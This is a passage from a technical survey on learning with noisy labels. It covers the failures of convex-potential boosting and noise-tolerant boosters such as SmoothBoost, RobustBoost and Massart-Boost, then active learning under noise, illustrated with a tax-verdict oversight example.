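φ flattens out on the right but stays steep on the left, so once z is large enough, extra confidence adds more loss on the wrong labels than it removes on the right ones, and f′ becomes positive. The first condition therefore keeps a below some fixed limit however small γ is, so h1's contribution γa to the small examples shrinks towards zero with γ. Because 5f′(0) is more negative than 2f′(0), the second condition cannot hold if γb is also near zero, so γb must stay above some positive number. For a small enough γ, b is therefore larger than a, and the classifier gets the penalizers wrong. Without noise, f′ never becomes positive, so a has no such limit.

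Long and Servedio also considered two common remedies for overfitting: stopping boosting early and limiting the total size of the votes. To show that early stopping can fail, they rotated the four points so that the bad solution lies exactly along one of the weak classifiers, and the booster reaches it in the first round. For any limit on the votes set in advance, they constructed a dataset on which the booster gets close to half the examples wrong. All the scores on that dataset are so near zero that the penalty is almost a straight line, and the booster gains about as much from raising the score of a correct answer as from fixing a wrong one. This construction would also work with clean labels, so it shows a weakness of the remedy more than an effect of noise. Long and Servedio left open whether a limit chosen after seeing the data could help, though they doubted it.

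### What gentler weighting buys

The theorem uses weak classifiers that report confidences. To see whether plain yes-or-no classifiers fail too, Long and Servedio generated 100 datasets with 21 features, each equal to +1 or −1, and used every feature as a weak classifier. Each dataset had 4,000 examples of three types:

| Type | Number | Features that match the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1,000 | All 21 |
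| Puller | 1,000 | The first 11 |
| Penalizer | 2,000 | 5 of the first 11 and 6 of the last 10 |

A majority vote of all 21 features classifies every example correctly, but a vote of only the first 11 gets every penalizer wrong. Long and Servedio flipped 10% of the labels and ran each booster for 100 rounds. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. The majority vote of all 21 features would have had 0% error against the true labels, or about 10% against the noisy ones.

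Gentler weighting helped here, but not by much. The four-example construction shows how the benefit depends on the noise rate. Solving the two conditions above for the point where the penalizers' score reaches zero gives the value of γ below which each penalty fails:

| Penalty | Fails below, at 10% noise | Fails below, at 1% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (AdaBoost) | γ = 0.074 | γ = 0.050 |
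| Logistic (LogitBoost) | γ = 0.057 | γ = 0.0085 |
| MadaBoost's | γ = 0.037 | γ = 0.0043 |

At 1% noise, the two gentler penalties fail only when γ, the smallest margin of the correct rule, is very small. AdaBoost's penalty fails at much larger values of γ. This difference could matter in practice, but at any noise rate above zero, each penalty still fails for some small enough γ.

In the theorem, an opponent chooses the dataset after seeing the penalty and the noise rate. An overseer usually has one dataset and wants to know how much label noise a booster can tolerate on it. Long and Servedio do not rule out that convex boosters tolerate noise up to a rate that depends on γ.

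### Changing the loss

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, set out two ways around the theorem, which are to change the loss (the penalty) or to change the model. For the first, they proposed the "unhinged" loss, which is simply 1 − z. It is convex, but it keeps falling below zero as z grows, so it isn't a convex potential.

Its advantage under random noise takes one line to show. If a score z agrees with the true label, the average loss over right and wrong labels is

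(1−η)(1 − z) + η(1 + z) = 1 − (1−2η)z

The unhinged loss is a straight line. Noise makes it less steep but does not change which votes minimise it, provided that something limits the size of the votes. Without a limit, larger votes would keep lowering the loss. The reward for a confident correct answer offsets the penalty for confidently contradicting a wrong label. On the four-example dataset with γ = 0.02, minimising the unhinged loss gets every answer right. Van Rooyen and colleagues also proved that it is the only convex loss, up to rescaling and shifting, with a strong version of this robustness.

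But being robust in this sense only means doing no worse with noise than without it. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a dataset on which the unhinged loss produces an error of 50% even when every label is correct. All the true labels are again +1. A quarter of the weight is at (1, 0), a quarter at a point very close to (0, 1), and half at (γ, −2γ). The solution's votes are proportional to the average of the points, which for γ = 0.02 is about (0.265, 0.230). The last point's score is then proportional to 0.02 × 0.265 − 0.04 × 0.230 ≈ −0.004. Half the data is therefore misclassified, although h1 alone would classify every point correctly.

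The unhinged loss has the same slope everywhere, so every example keeps the same weight whether the model gets it right or wrong. A booster that minimises this loss therefore chooses the same weak classifier in every round. The equal weights make the loss immune to random noise, but AdaBoost combines weak classifiers into a strong one by giving more weight to mistakes. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss gives reasonable accuracy on natural data, so their example, like the earlier theorem, is a worst case.

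### Changing the model

*Composite Binary Losses* (2009) raised the question of whether robustness to label noise is a property of the loss, the algorithm or the combination of the two. In *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), Mansour, Nock and Williamson argue that in Long and Servedio's case the linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed weak classifiers, causes the failure.

A more flexible model would not have to choose between errors with small penalties and errors with large ones. If the probability that an input has the label +1 is p, random noise at a rate η below one half changes it to (1−2η)p + η, which is on the same side of one half as p. The noise therefore doesn't change the answers of a model that can give every input its own score, as van Rooyen and colleagues prove for a class of losses that includes all convex potentials. On the four examples with 10% noise,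 such a model would minimise the exponential penalty by giving every point a score of 1.10, and it would classify all of them correctly. The linear model cannot do this, because its two votes determine the scores at all three positions. Long and Servedio similarly note that an unrestricted model could give all its errors equally small penalties.

Mansour and colleagues built a booster called ModaBoost that can train several kinds of model with convex losses. They ran it on Long and Servedio's dataset with four losses. Linear models fell to 50% accuracy when γ was small. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar examples, reached the best possible prediction every time, and trees did so in a single round. This is an easy test for trees because every true label is +1, so a tree with no splits can predict +1 everywhere. Their stronger, more general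 result is that random noise below one half does not change the prediction at any leaf (an end point of the tree) if the loss is symmetric, meaning it treats the two labels alike. This is because the majority label at each leaf stays the majority.

That result assumes the booster trains on the whole distribution. In a finite dataset, a leaf may hold only a few examples, and most of their labels may be wrong by chance. At a noise rate of 10%, if all the examples in a leaf have the same true label, this happens 10% of the time with one example, 2.8% with three and 0.9% with five. Dietterich also boosted decision trees, and noise still badly damaged the resulting models. A richer model avoids Long and Servedio's failure but can fit individual wrong labels. It also needs more data, as van Rooyen and colleagues point out, and ModaBoost's guarantee for trees allows exponentially more rounds than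 its guarantee for linear models.

In their 2022 paper, Mansour, Nock and Williamson warn against blaming the loss, the algorithm or the model alone, and leave open whether other widely used combinations of the three can fail as badly. In a later version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), they write that neither losses nor algorithms are to blame. The more cautious 2022 version fits the evidence better, because changing either the loss or the model is enough to avoid the failure on the four examples, though each change has its own drawback.

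Long and Servedio's theorem still holds as a worst-case result about one such combination. It rules out a general guarantee that boosting a linear model with a convex potential will tolerate random label noise, but does not predict the error on a particular dataset. Even with a fifth of the labels wrong, AdaBoost beat a single tree on three of Dietterich's nine datasets.

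## Boosting methods that tolerate wrong labels, and what each gives up

AdaBoost keeps adding weight to an example as long as the combined vote contradicts its label. Researchers have built boosters that limit this growth in various ways, and some have been proven to work despite label noise. Most of these boosters are less accurate on rare cases as a result.

### Capping the weight of each example

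SmoothBoost never lets an example's weight exceed a fixed multiple of its starting weight. Servedio motivates this cap with a dataset of m examples, 1% of them corrupted, and a weak learner that works as long as corrupted examples hold at most 10% of the total weight. If no example weighs more than 10/m, the corrupted ones stay within that 10%. If weights can reach 20/m, the corrupted examples may hold 20%, and the weak learner may fail.

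The same reasoning gives a general bound. Suppose a fraction η of the m labels is wrong, and no example gets more than C times its uniform weight of 1/m. Then there are ηm wrong labels with a weight of at most C/m each, so

noise share ≤ ηm × C/m = ηC

The noise share is therefore at most the noise rate times the largest concentration factor. This holds whatever the cause of the errors, even in the malicious model. The share reaches this bound only when every wrong label is at the cap.

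SmoothBoost gives each example a number between 0 and 1, and divides these numbers by their sum to get the weights. An example's number is 1 while the combined vote for its label is below a target margin, and shrinks as the vote rises above it. The algorithm stops once the average of the numbers falls below a chosen κ. Until then, the m numbers sum to at least κm, so no example can weigh more than 1/(κm), a concentration factor of 1/κ.

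The stopping rule also determines the accuracy. Every example that the final vote gets wrong still has the number 1, and all the numbers add up to less than κm, so fewer than κm examples are wrong. A lower cap requires a larger κ, which lets more examples stay wrong. In Servedio's example, a cap of 10 means that κ is 10%, so SmoothBoost guarantees only 90% agreement with the labels. For a weak learner that tolerates a noise share of 25%, the trade-off looks like this:

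| Noise rate | Highest safe concentration factor | Examples that may stay wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 4% |
| 5% | 5 | 20% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 40% |

SmoothBoost is also slower. If the weak learner is right 60% of the time and κ is 10%, it needs up to about 2,100 rounds to reach its guarantee, compared with 116 for AdaBoost.

A better algorithm could not use a much lower cap. Suppose that a fraction κ of the examples forms a special group, and that the weak learner keeps returning a classifier that is wrong on the group and right on everything else. The classifier's weighted error is the group's share of the weight. The weak learner can meet its requirement with this classifier until the booster raises that share to nearly one half, so the booster needs a concentration factor of about 1/(2κ) to learn the group. Servedio proves by a different argument that SmoothBoost's cap is as low as possible,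 up to a constant factor. Learning a rare kind of case requires concentration, which can raise the noise share by the same factor.

Capping the weights does not make the weak learner robust. LogitBoost also limits its weights, but *A more robust boosting algorithm* reports that it misclassified 22.6% of the examples in Long and Servedio's data when 10% of the labels were wrong. Even a weak learner that can return the perfect rule loses its advantage once half the weight is on wrong labels. At a noise rate of 10%, the bound rules this out only for caps below 5, so SmoothBoost can't guarantee an error below 20%.

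Full proofs cover much lower noise rates. Servedio combined SmoothBoost with a simple weak learner for linear rules. For a target error of 10% and a margin of 0.1, the proof covers malicious noise up to about 0.03%. For many kinds of rules, no algorithm can reach that target error if the malicious noise is above about 9%.

SmoothBoost suggests that overseers should estimate the noise rate before deciding how much to emphasise failures, and should keep the noise rate times the concentration factor below the share of wrong labels that training can tolerate.

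### Reducing the weight of persistent failures

When a booster caps example weights, an example can stay at the cap until training ends. Freund's boosters eventually lower the weight of an example that the combined vote keeps getting badly wrong.

The earliest of these methods, boost-by-majority, uses a target error to fix the number of rounds in advance. Late in the run, it gives little weight to examples so far on the wrong side that the remaining rounds are unlikely to correct them, and it counts these examples towards the target error. It also gives every classifier one vote, however accurate the classifier is. BrownBoost removes that limitation. *An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm* (Freund, 2001) derives BrownBoost by making each round's contribution infinitely small, which leads to the equations for Brownian motion. With a target error of zero, BrownBoost becomes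 AdaBoost.

RobustBoost, the algorithm in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, is a variant of BrownBoost that aims for a chosen margin on most examples. The weight of an example with margin m is

w = exp(−(m − μ)² / (2σ²))

This is a bell curve with its peak at μ and width σ, both of which change during training. By the end, the peak is at the target margin, and in Freund's experiments the width is 0.1. With a target margin of zero, an example at m = −0.5 then has less than a hundred-thousandth of the weight of an example at m = 0. AdaBoost would give the first example 1.65 times the weight of the second. RobustBoost's penalty levels off for very negative margins, so the penalty is not convex, and Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to RobustBoost.

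Freund tested RobustBoost on Long and Servedio's dataset and on a second artificial one, in which each input is a list of 20 random numbers between 0 and 1 and the label depends on the sum of the first five. The errors against the true labels were:

| Data | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Servedio's, 10% wrong labels | 24.3% | 22.6% | 0.9% |
| Sum of five numbers, 10% wrong labels | 11.5% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
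| Sum of five numbers, 20% wrong labels | 15.6% | 11.2% | 6.5% |

On Long and Servedio's data, RobustBoost soon gave almost no weight to the large-margin examples, whether their labels were right or wrong, so the mislabelled ones stopped distorting the vote. This result depends on the settings. With a target margin of zero instead of 0.2, the error was 5.5%.

RobustBoost's high-confidence predictions were also reliable. On the second dataset with 10% noise, about a tenth of the test examples had scores close to zero, and RobustBoost misclassified only 0.9% of the others.

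These results are impressive, but both datasets are artificial and the noise is random. Freund notes that the claim needs more experiments, including on real data. The user must also choose the target error. Freund used 14% for Long and Servedio's data, and 15% and 25% for the other dataset. If the target is too low, the algorithm never finishes, so in practice users search for the lowest value that lets it finish in a reasonable time.

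RobustBoost also can't tell a wrong label from a correct label on an unusual case. If the tax model keeps failing on the four questions about people who changed country mid-year, those questions may have much the same margins as four questions with wrong verdicts, and RobustBoost would drop all eight. An overseer who follows this approach would stop adding weight to a case after several failed rounds, and would decide beforehand how many real failures it is acceptable to miss as a result.

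### Weighting groups of cases instead of single labels

Another approach is to make a single label matter less when setting the weights. Kalai and Servedio, in *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, do this with a branching program. This is a kind of decision tree in which separate paths can join up again. Each input passes through a series of yes-or-no tests, which are the weak classifiers, until it reaches a leaf that holds an answer. The booster builds the program as follows:

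1. Take the examples that reach a leaf and rebalance them, so that positives and negatives have equal weight.
2. Train the weak learner on them, and use its classifier to split the leaf in two.
3. Merge leaves that have similar shares of positives, as long as the merges undo less than half of what the split achieved.
4. Repeat.

The rebalancing matters because a weak learner only has to do better than guessing. If 80% of the examples at a leaf are positive, a classifier that always predicts "positive" is right 80% of the time but gives the booster no information.

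In AdaBoost, a wrong label can raise an example's weight in every round, and these increases multiply. In the branching program, the weight depends only on which leaf the example has reached and how common its label is there. Two examples with the same label at the same leaf have equal weight, however often earlier classifiers contradicted their labels.

Label noise makes the rebalancing harder. Suppose that positives are the minority at a leaf. The booster discards some of the examples labelled negative until the true classes are equal, but this leaves a higher noise rate among the true negatives than among the true positives. To even this out, it randomly changes some of the positive labels to negative. If p is the true share of positives at the leaf and η is the original noise rate, the noise rate in the rebalanced data is

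η′ = η(1 − p) / (p + η − 2pη)

At an original noise rate of 10%, this gives:

| True positives at the leaf | Noise rate after rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 11% | 47% |
| 10% | 50% |

When positives in a leaf are as rare as label errors, the rebalanced labels are no better than coin flips. The booster stops working on the leaf shortly before that point and predicts the majority class there.

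Kalai and Servedio proved that under random classification noise, this method can bring the error on the true labels arbitrarily close to the noise rate in a reasonable amount of time. With a 10% noise rate, the final classifier may still be wrong about as often as the labels it learned from. The program also grows roughly with 1/γ⁴, where γ is the weak learner's advantage, while AdaBoost's vote grows with 1/γ². For an advantage of 0.1, that is 10,000 against 100, ignoring constants. The method also depends on the noise being uniform, and Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that it does not work under Massart noise in its current form.

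The closest equivalent in oversight is to weight whole kinds of cases and balance the verdicts within each kind, without giving extra weight to individual cases where the model and the overseer conflict. For example, the tax company could give all pension questions three times the usual weight, including those where the reviewers marked the answer right.

### Relabelling at random

Kalai and Kanade's *Potential-Based Agnostic Boosting* changes the examples' labels instead of their weights. The booster keeps an example's given label with probability min(1, exp(−z)), where z is the combined vote's current score for that label, and otherwise chooses a label by coin flip. The weak learner then trains on the resulting labels.

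An example with z = 2 keeps its label 13.5% of the time and otherwise gets one by coin flip, so the weak learner sees the original label about 57% of the time. Since coin flips favour no classifier on average, the example has the same average influence as it would with a weight of 0.135. Feldman's similar method in *Agnostic Boosting* splits each example into two copies with opposite labels and suitable weights.

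The inputs don't change, so the weak learner only has to work on one input distribution. Kalai and Kanade use this to give short proofs that an algorithm can learn decision trees and linear rules with adversarial noise when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

Their booster can also correct overconfidence. In each round, it can add the reverse of its own current vote if that fits the relabelled data better than the weak learner's new classifier. This moves every score towards zero.

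Even under adversarial noise, the final vote is guaranteed to agree with the given labels almost as often as the best classifier in a chosen class does. This is consistent with Long and Servedio's theorem, even though the underlying penalty is the same as MadaBoost's, because the method differs in two ways. It has the reversal step, which an ordinary convex potential booster lacks, and it assumes a stronger weak learner. Whatever the labels are, the weak learner must achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best classifier's advantage over guessing. Long and Servedio's single features do not meet this requirement, because at the bad solution none of them has any advantage on the reweighted labels, while the correct majority vote still does.

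Relabelling alone does not lower the noise share. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the combined vote gives every true answer a score of 2. Each of the 900 correct labels then has an influence of 0.135 and each of the 100 wrong ones has an influence of 1, so the wrong labels have 45% of the total influence. The guarantee still holds because the booster tests the votes from all its rounds on a labelled sample and keeps the best vote, so later rounds that fit the noise do little harm.

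With γ = 0.1, the proof requires 290,000 rounds for the final vote's error to come within about 5 percentage points of the best classifier's. In preliminary experiments, the algorithm performed about as well as MadaBoost, so the changes may matter more for the proof than in practice. An overseer could apply the idea by keeping the same mix of questions in training as in actual use and giving less weight to verdicts that the model already matches confidently.

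### Withholding confident cases

Under Massart noise, where the chance of a wrong label varies between inputs, the weak learner needs the right label to outweigh the wrong one on every input. Capping the weights is not enough to ensure this.

Suppose that reviewers give the wrong verdict on a certain tax question 10% of the time, and that the model is right about it with a score of size s. SmoothBoost-style weighting gives a wrong label a weight of 1 and a right one a weight of exp(−s). The wrong labels' share of the weight on this question is then

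0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 exp(−s))

This reaches one half at s = ln 9, or about 2.2. If the model becomes any more confident, training on the question pushes it towards the wrong answer.

Massart-Boost, an algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues, therefore withholds every example on which the combined vote is very confident, whatever its label. Withholding only those whose labels agree with the vote would make things worse, because the remaining high-confidence examples would all have labels that contradict it. If the weak learner can tolerate a noise rate of up to 45% on each input, the cutoff in the tax example is a score of about 2.0.

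The combined vote can be confident and wrong, so after each round the algorithm checks how often the vote disagrees with the labels on the withheld examples. If the rate is clearly above η, the upper bound on the noise, label errors alone cannot explain it, and the algorithm moves the scores of all the withheld examples slightly towards zero, which returns them to training. Otherwise, they stay out. Training stops when little weight is left on the examples still in use.

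The final error is just above η, by an amount that depends on the weak learner, and the number of rounds is not much larger than AdaBoost's. With η at 10% and a weak learner that tolerates 45% noise, a simplified version of the theorem allows disagreement with about 14.4% of the given labels and an error of about 16% on the true answers. But η is the noise rate on the worst inputs, so if reviewers are wrong on 5% of all questions and on 40% of one kind, the theorem guarantees only an error a little above 40%.

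Overseers could use this method with almost no changes. They would leave out the cases on which the model is very confident, but regularly compare the model's answers on a random sample of those cases with the overseer's verdicts. If the answers and verdicts disagree more often than the overseer's own errors can explain, they would put the cases back. If the tax reviewers are wrong at most 10% of the time and disagree with 8% of the model's confident answers, the company can leave those questions out. If the reviewers disagree with 18%, the model must be wrong on some of them. The check cannot find errors that the model and the reviewers share.

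### When real failures are rarer than wrong labels

Rare cases cause trouble for several of these methods, and Kalai and Servedio show why with a small table. Let p be the share of positives, which in an oversight setting could be the answers that are real failures, and let η be the rate of random noise. All cases then fall into four groups:

| | Label is wrong | Label is right |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure | pη | p(1 − η) |
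| Good answer | (1 − p)η | (1 − p)(1 − η) |

The cases labelled as failures are the real failures with right labels and the good answers with wrong ones. If p is below η, most of them are good answers. The arithmetic is the same as for disagreements between a model and an overseer, with the share of real failures in place of the model's error rate. For 1,000 answers and a noise rate of 10%, the average numbers are:

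| Real failures | Real failures labelled as failures | Good answers labelled as failures | Real share of the labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Rare failures are a problem for any booster. A classifier that calls every answer good is then right most of the time, so a weak learner can return it and still meet its requirement. To get anything more useful, the booster has to give real failures about half the weight. Keeping only the cases labelled as failures doesn't achieve this when p is below η, because most of those cases are actually good answers.

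### The noise rate as a lower limit

Kalai and Servedio turned this observation into a proof that no efficient black-box booster can reliably get its error below the noise rate. A black-box booster can run the weak learner on any data but cannot inspect the learner's code. All the boosting algorithms Kalai and Servedio knew of work this way.

The proof uses a weak learner that gives the booster as little help as a weak learner is allowed to give. It has the correct answers built in, but returns them only if nearly half the examples it receives are distinct real positives. A booster might try to get around this by repeatedly sending the same few examples, in case some are positive. The weak learner therefore memorises the majority label of any example that appears often and answers "negative" on everything else, which the booster could have worked out alone.

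The correct answers also look random to any efficient algorithm, so the booster can't learn them without the weak learner's help. This step assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because a booster with unlimited time could try every guess about which labels are wrong.

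Suppose the noise rate is 10% and that 9% of the answers are real failures. A model that never reports a failure has an error of 9%. With the unhelpful weak learner, any efficient black-box booster has only a negligible chance of reducing this error to 8%. The branching-program method is therefore about as accurate as any efficient black-box method can be under random noise.

The result is less discouraging for oversight because real training algorithms are not designed to be unhelpful. An overseer can also get a second verdict on the same input, whereas the booster in the proof almost never receives the same input twice.

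The limit is stricter for Massart noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved, under the same cryptographic assumption, that no efficient black-box booster can achieve an error significantly below the worst-case noise rate η, even if the average rate is far lower. They measure error against the given labels, whereas Kalai and Servedio measure it against the true ones.

In their construction, nearly all inputs have the same true answer. A small group of these inputs has very noisy labels, and the booster cannot identify those inputs. If it doesn't change the weights, the weak learner can return the common answer for everything. If it gives the rare label more weight, it also strengthens the wrong labels in the noisy group. Once those outweigh the group's correct labels, the weak learner is no longer guaranteed to return anything useful.

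Requiring more of the weak learner removes the limit for random noise. Kalai and Servedio give an example of how little the usual definition requires. Suppose the correct label is positive only when three yes-or-no features are all "yes", and a classifier predicts positive only when all three are "no". With random features, the classifier is right 75% of the time, so it counts as a good weak classifier even though it misses every real positive.

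They therefore define an "okay learner", whose classifiers must do better than guessing on the average of two error rates, one for positives and one for negatives. A classifier that always answers "negative" scores 50% on this measure, so it no longer qualifies. With an okay learner, the branching-program booster can reach any error rate above zero despite random noise.

Such a learner is possible because random noise weakens real patterns without reversing them. Suppose that 5% of answers are real failures, 10% of labels are wrong, and an invented citation appears in 80% of the failures and 20% of the good answers. Reviewers would then label 24% of the answers with an invented citation as failures, and 11% of those without one. Most of the answers labelled as failures are actually good, but the pattern is still easy to find given enough data. Overseers who care about a rare kind of failure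 should measure the model's accuracy on that kind separately, since a model may score well overall and still miss all of them.

### Agnostic boosting in 2025 and 2026

Recent theoretical work has focused on adversarial noise, also called the agnostic model. The aim is a final error within a small ε of the error of the best classifier in a chosen class.

The weak learner must meet a condition like Kalai and Kanade's, but on every distribution of inputs. A classifier's correlation is the share of labels it matches minus the share it contradicts. The weak learner's correlation must be at least γ times that of the best classifier in the class, minus a small allowance ε₀. For example, if the best classifier matches 90% of the labels, its correlation is 0.8. With γ = 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.02, the weak learner needs a correlation of at least 0.06, which means matching at least 53% of the labels.

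Earlier efficient methods needed the allowance ε₀ to shrink along with the target ε. In *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025) showed that any weak learner with γ larger than ε₀ is enough. The number of examples their method needs grows roughly with 1/(γ²ε²), compared with 1/(γ⁴ε⁴) for Kalai and Kanade's. If γ and ε are both 0.1, their method needs about 10,000 examples and Kalai and Kanade's needs 100 million, ignoring constants and the complexity of the weak classifiers. They conjectured that this growth rate is close to the best possible, and a later lower bound confirmed it. But the algorithm builds on the idea of boosting every possible relabelling of the training set and picking the best result, and even 100 examples have about 10³⁰ relabellings.

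*Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice, January 2026) reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in the number of examples, provided that everything else stays fixed. But the bound on the number of runs grows as n to the power m₀ + 3, where n is the size of the training set and m₀ is the number of examples the weak learner needs per run. For m₀ = 50 and n = 10,000, that is 10²¹², so the result is of theoretical interest for now.

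Agnostic boosting also leaves much of the difficulty to the weak learner, whose condition is much harder to meet than the 53% makes it sound. The condition must hold for every distribution of inputs and every way of labelling them, including when an adversary chooses which labels are wrong. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that even for linear rules, finding a classifier that does slightly better than chance in this setting is computationally intractable.

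Even with a weak learner that met the condition, agnostic boosting would not protect the tax company from its outdated verdicts, because it compares classifiers by how well they match the given labels. If reviewers consistently apply last year's rules to 5% of the questions, a model that follows current law everywhere fails to match 5% of their labels, while one that has learned the outdated rules matches them all. If the class contains both models, the guarantee favours the outdated one.

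## Active learning: what noisy labels cost when the learner chooses the questions

A booster works with existing labels, while an active learner chooses which cases reviewers label next, usually those where its predictions are least certain. This is input-based selection, so it is safe only if reviewers label those cases about as accurately as the rest, and often they don't.

### Searching for a threshold

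Suppose a tax deduction applies to people who work from home for more than some share of the year, and a model has to learn the cutoff from reviewers' verdicts on individual cases. If the reviewers label randomly chosen cases, the cutoff must lie between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". That gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels, the figure that *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives for random sampling.

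An active learner can ask about the middle case first, then about the middle of whichever half still contains the cutoff, and so on. Each answer halves the range where the cutoff could be, so about log₂(1/ε) answers are enough. Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning* that this search needs about 20 labels where random labelling needs a million.

### When every answer is equally unreliable

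Binary search treats every answer as correct. If the true cutoff is 30% and the reviewer gets the first question, at 50%, wrong, the search moves to the upper half and never returns to the lower half. Even if every later answer is right, it ends at 50% and misclassifies everyone between 30% and 50%.

Under random classification noise, the learner can compensate for wrong answers by asking each question several times. Suppose a "yes" counts as +1 and a "no" as −1. At a noise rate of η, the average answer to a question whose true answer is "yes" falls from 1 to 1 − 2η, while single answers still scatter by about 1. The average of k answers scatters by about 1/√k, so k has to be around 1/(1 − 2η)² to distinguish the true answer from the noise. At 10% noise, taking the majority of nine answers to each of 20 questions gets all 20 right about 98% of the time, using 180 answers in total.

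Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, describe a method that spreads the repetition more cleverly. The learner starts with equal belief in every possible cutoff and asks about the midpoint. At 10% noise, it multiplies its belief in the half that the answer points to by 1.8 and its belief in the other half by 0.2. The next question goes to the point that splits the total belief in two, which is at 28% if the first answer pointed downwards. A wrong answer therefore delays the search without ruining it. For a version of this method, the expected error after n answers is at most √2 exp(−nc²/2), where c is one half minus the noise rate. This gives the following numbers for an error of one in a million:

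| Noise rate | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Answers that are enough, by this bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | about 110 |
| 10% | 1.6 | about 180 |
| 20% | 2.8 | about 310 |
| 40% | 25 | about 2,800 |
| 45% | 100 | about 11,300 |

The bound is loose, since 20 answers are enough without noise, but noise multiplies the number of answers needed by a fixed factor at any target error. Labelling randomly chosen examples still takes on the order of a million labels or more, so active learning still avoids most of that labelling.

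The same bound holds under Massart noise, with c equal to one half minus the highest noise rate on any input. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) makes the more general point that noise bounded below one half changes the number of questions in active learning only by constant and logarithmic factors.

Those constants can be large, and they depend mainly on the noise rate near the cutoff, where the learner asks nearly all its questions. Suppose the reviewers are wrong on 5% of all cases but on 40% of those near the cutoff. The learner then needs about 25 times as many labels as it would without noise, whereas 5% noise near the cutoff would require only 1.2 times as many.

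Repeating a question also relies on errors being independent from one answer to the next. If every reviewer applies last year's cutoff, they will all give the same wrong answer, and the search will quickly settle on that cutoff instead of the current one.

### When answers get worse near the boundary

Massart noise still gives the learner a clear signal, because the reviewers' answers jump from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" at the cutoff. Castro and Nowak also studied the case where this jump disappears. In their model, the chance of a right answer at distance t from the cutoff exceeds one half by an amount proportional to t to the power κ − 1. There is a jump when κ = 1. When κ = 2, the advantage over guessing falls linearly to zero at the cutoff. They consider this case the most likely in practice, since small measurement errors in the inputs are enough to produce it. Larger values of κ widen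 the region around the cutoff where answers are barely better than guesses.

A rough calculation for κ = 2 shows the effect. To place the cutoff to within t, the learner has to detect an advantage of about t, which takes about 1/t² labels. An active learner can request all n labels near the cutoff, so t falls as n^(−1/2). If the examples to label are chosen at random, only about nt of them land within t of the cutoff, so t falls as n^(−1/3).

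Castro and Nowak measure the excess error, meaning how much more often a classifier conflicts with the labels than the best possible classifier does. A misplaced cutoff adds little to this, because the labels it gets wrong were almost coin flips anyway. For κ = 2, the excess error is proportional to t², so it falls as 1/n with active learning and as n^(−2/3) without. For general κ the powers are −κ/(2κ − 2) and −κ/(2κ − 1). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an excess error of 0.1% then takes this many labels:

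| κ | Active learning | Random labelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 250,000 | 500,000 |

Active learning is always ahead, but its lead shrinks as κ grows. The lead also shrinks when the boundary is a surface in many dimensions rather than a single point. With five features, κ = 2 and a boundary that is only just smooth, the powers are −1/3 for active learning and −2/7 for passive learning.

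Excess error is the right measure if the labels near the cutoff reflect real ambiguity. If the law has a definite cutoff and the reviewers are just unsure where it is, the right measure is the distance t. Locating the cutoff to within 1% then takes about 10,000 answers at κ = 2, compared with seven from a reviewer who is always right.

### Reviewers who can decline to answer

Many of these extra questions come from forcing the reviewer to guess. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) compares two labellers who are equally unreliable at a distance t from the cutoff. With probability 1 − t, one answers at random and the other declines to answer. Otherwise, both answer correctly. The learner needs on the order of 1/ε² questions to place the cutoff to within ε with the labeller who guesses, but only 1/ε with the one who declines. For ε = 1%, that is 10,000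 questions against 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The refusals help the learner find the cutoff. The labeller who guesses is right 50.5% of the time on questions one percentage point from the cutoff, and distinguishing that from 50% takes thousands of answers. The labeller who declines gives an answer to 1% of questions at that distance and to 2% at twice the distance, a difference that a few hundred questions can reveal.

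Yan and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly queries the labeller at points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along the remaining interval. If the labeller declines significantly more often at the midpoint than at the lower point, the algorithm discards the bottom quarter, because the cutoff cannot be there. It makes the same comparison at the upper end, and also compares the counts of "yes" and "no" in case they narrow the interval sooner. It does not need the labeller's rates of error or declining as inputs.

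This works only if reviewers decline more often as cases get closer to the cutoff. If they declined 68% of the time everywhere between 20% and 40%, their refusals would not help the learner locate the cutoff within that range, and it would have to rely on the noisy answers again. Confident mistakes are also a problem, since a reviewer who does not know the rules have changed has no reason to decline.

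*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) gives an algorithm whose classifier may abstain, but only on cases where the labels are close to coin flips. Because it doesn't have to resolve these cases, the algorithm needs exponentially fewer labels than active learning without abstention.

### Arbitrary errors

*Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) calls most active learning strategies "noise seeking" because the most informative cases also tend to be the noisiest. This is a serious weakness under adversarial noise. An adversary who knows that the learner will start at the midpoint can ruin a binary search by corrupting that one label.

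Their algorithm, A² (for "agnostic active"), keeps a set of candidate classifiers and works in rounds:

1. Draw cases at random, and request labels only for those on which at least two remaining candidates disagree.
2. Use these labels to compute an upper and a lower bound on each candidate's error.
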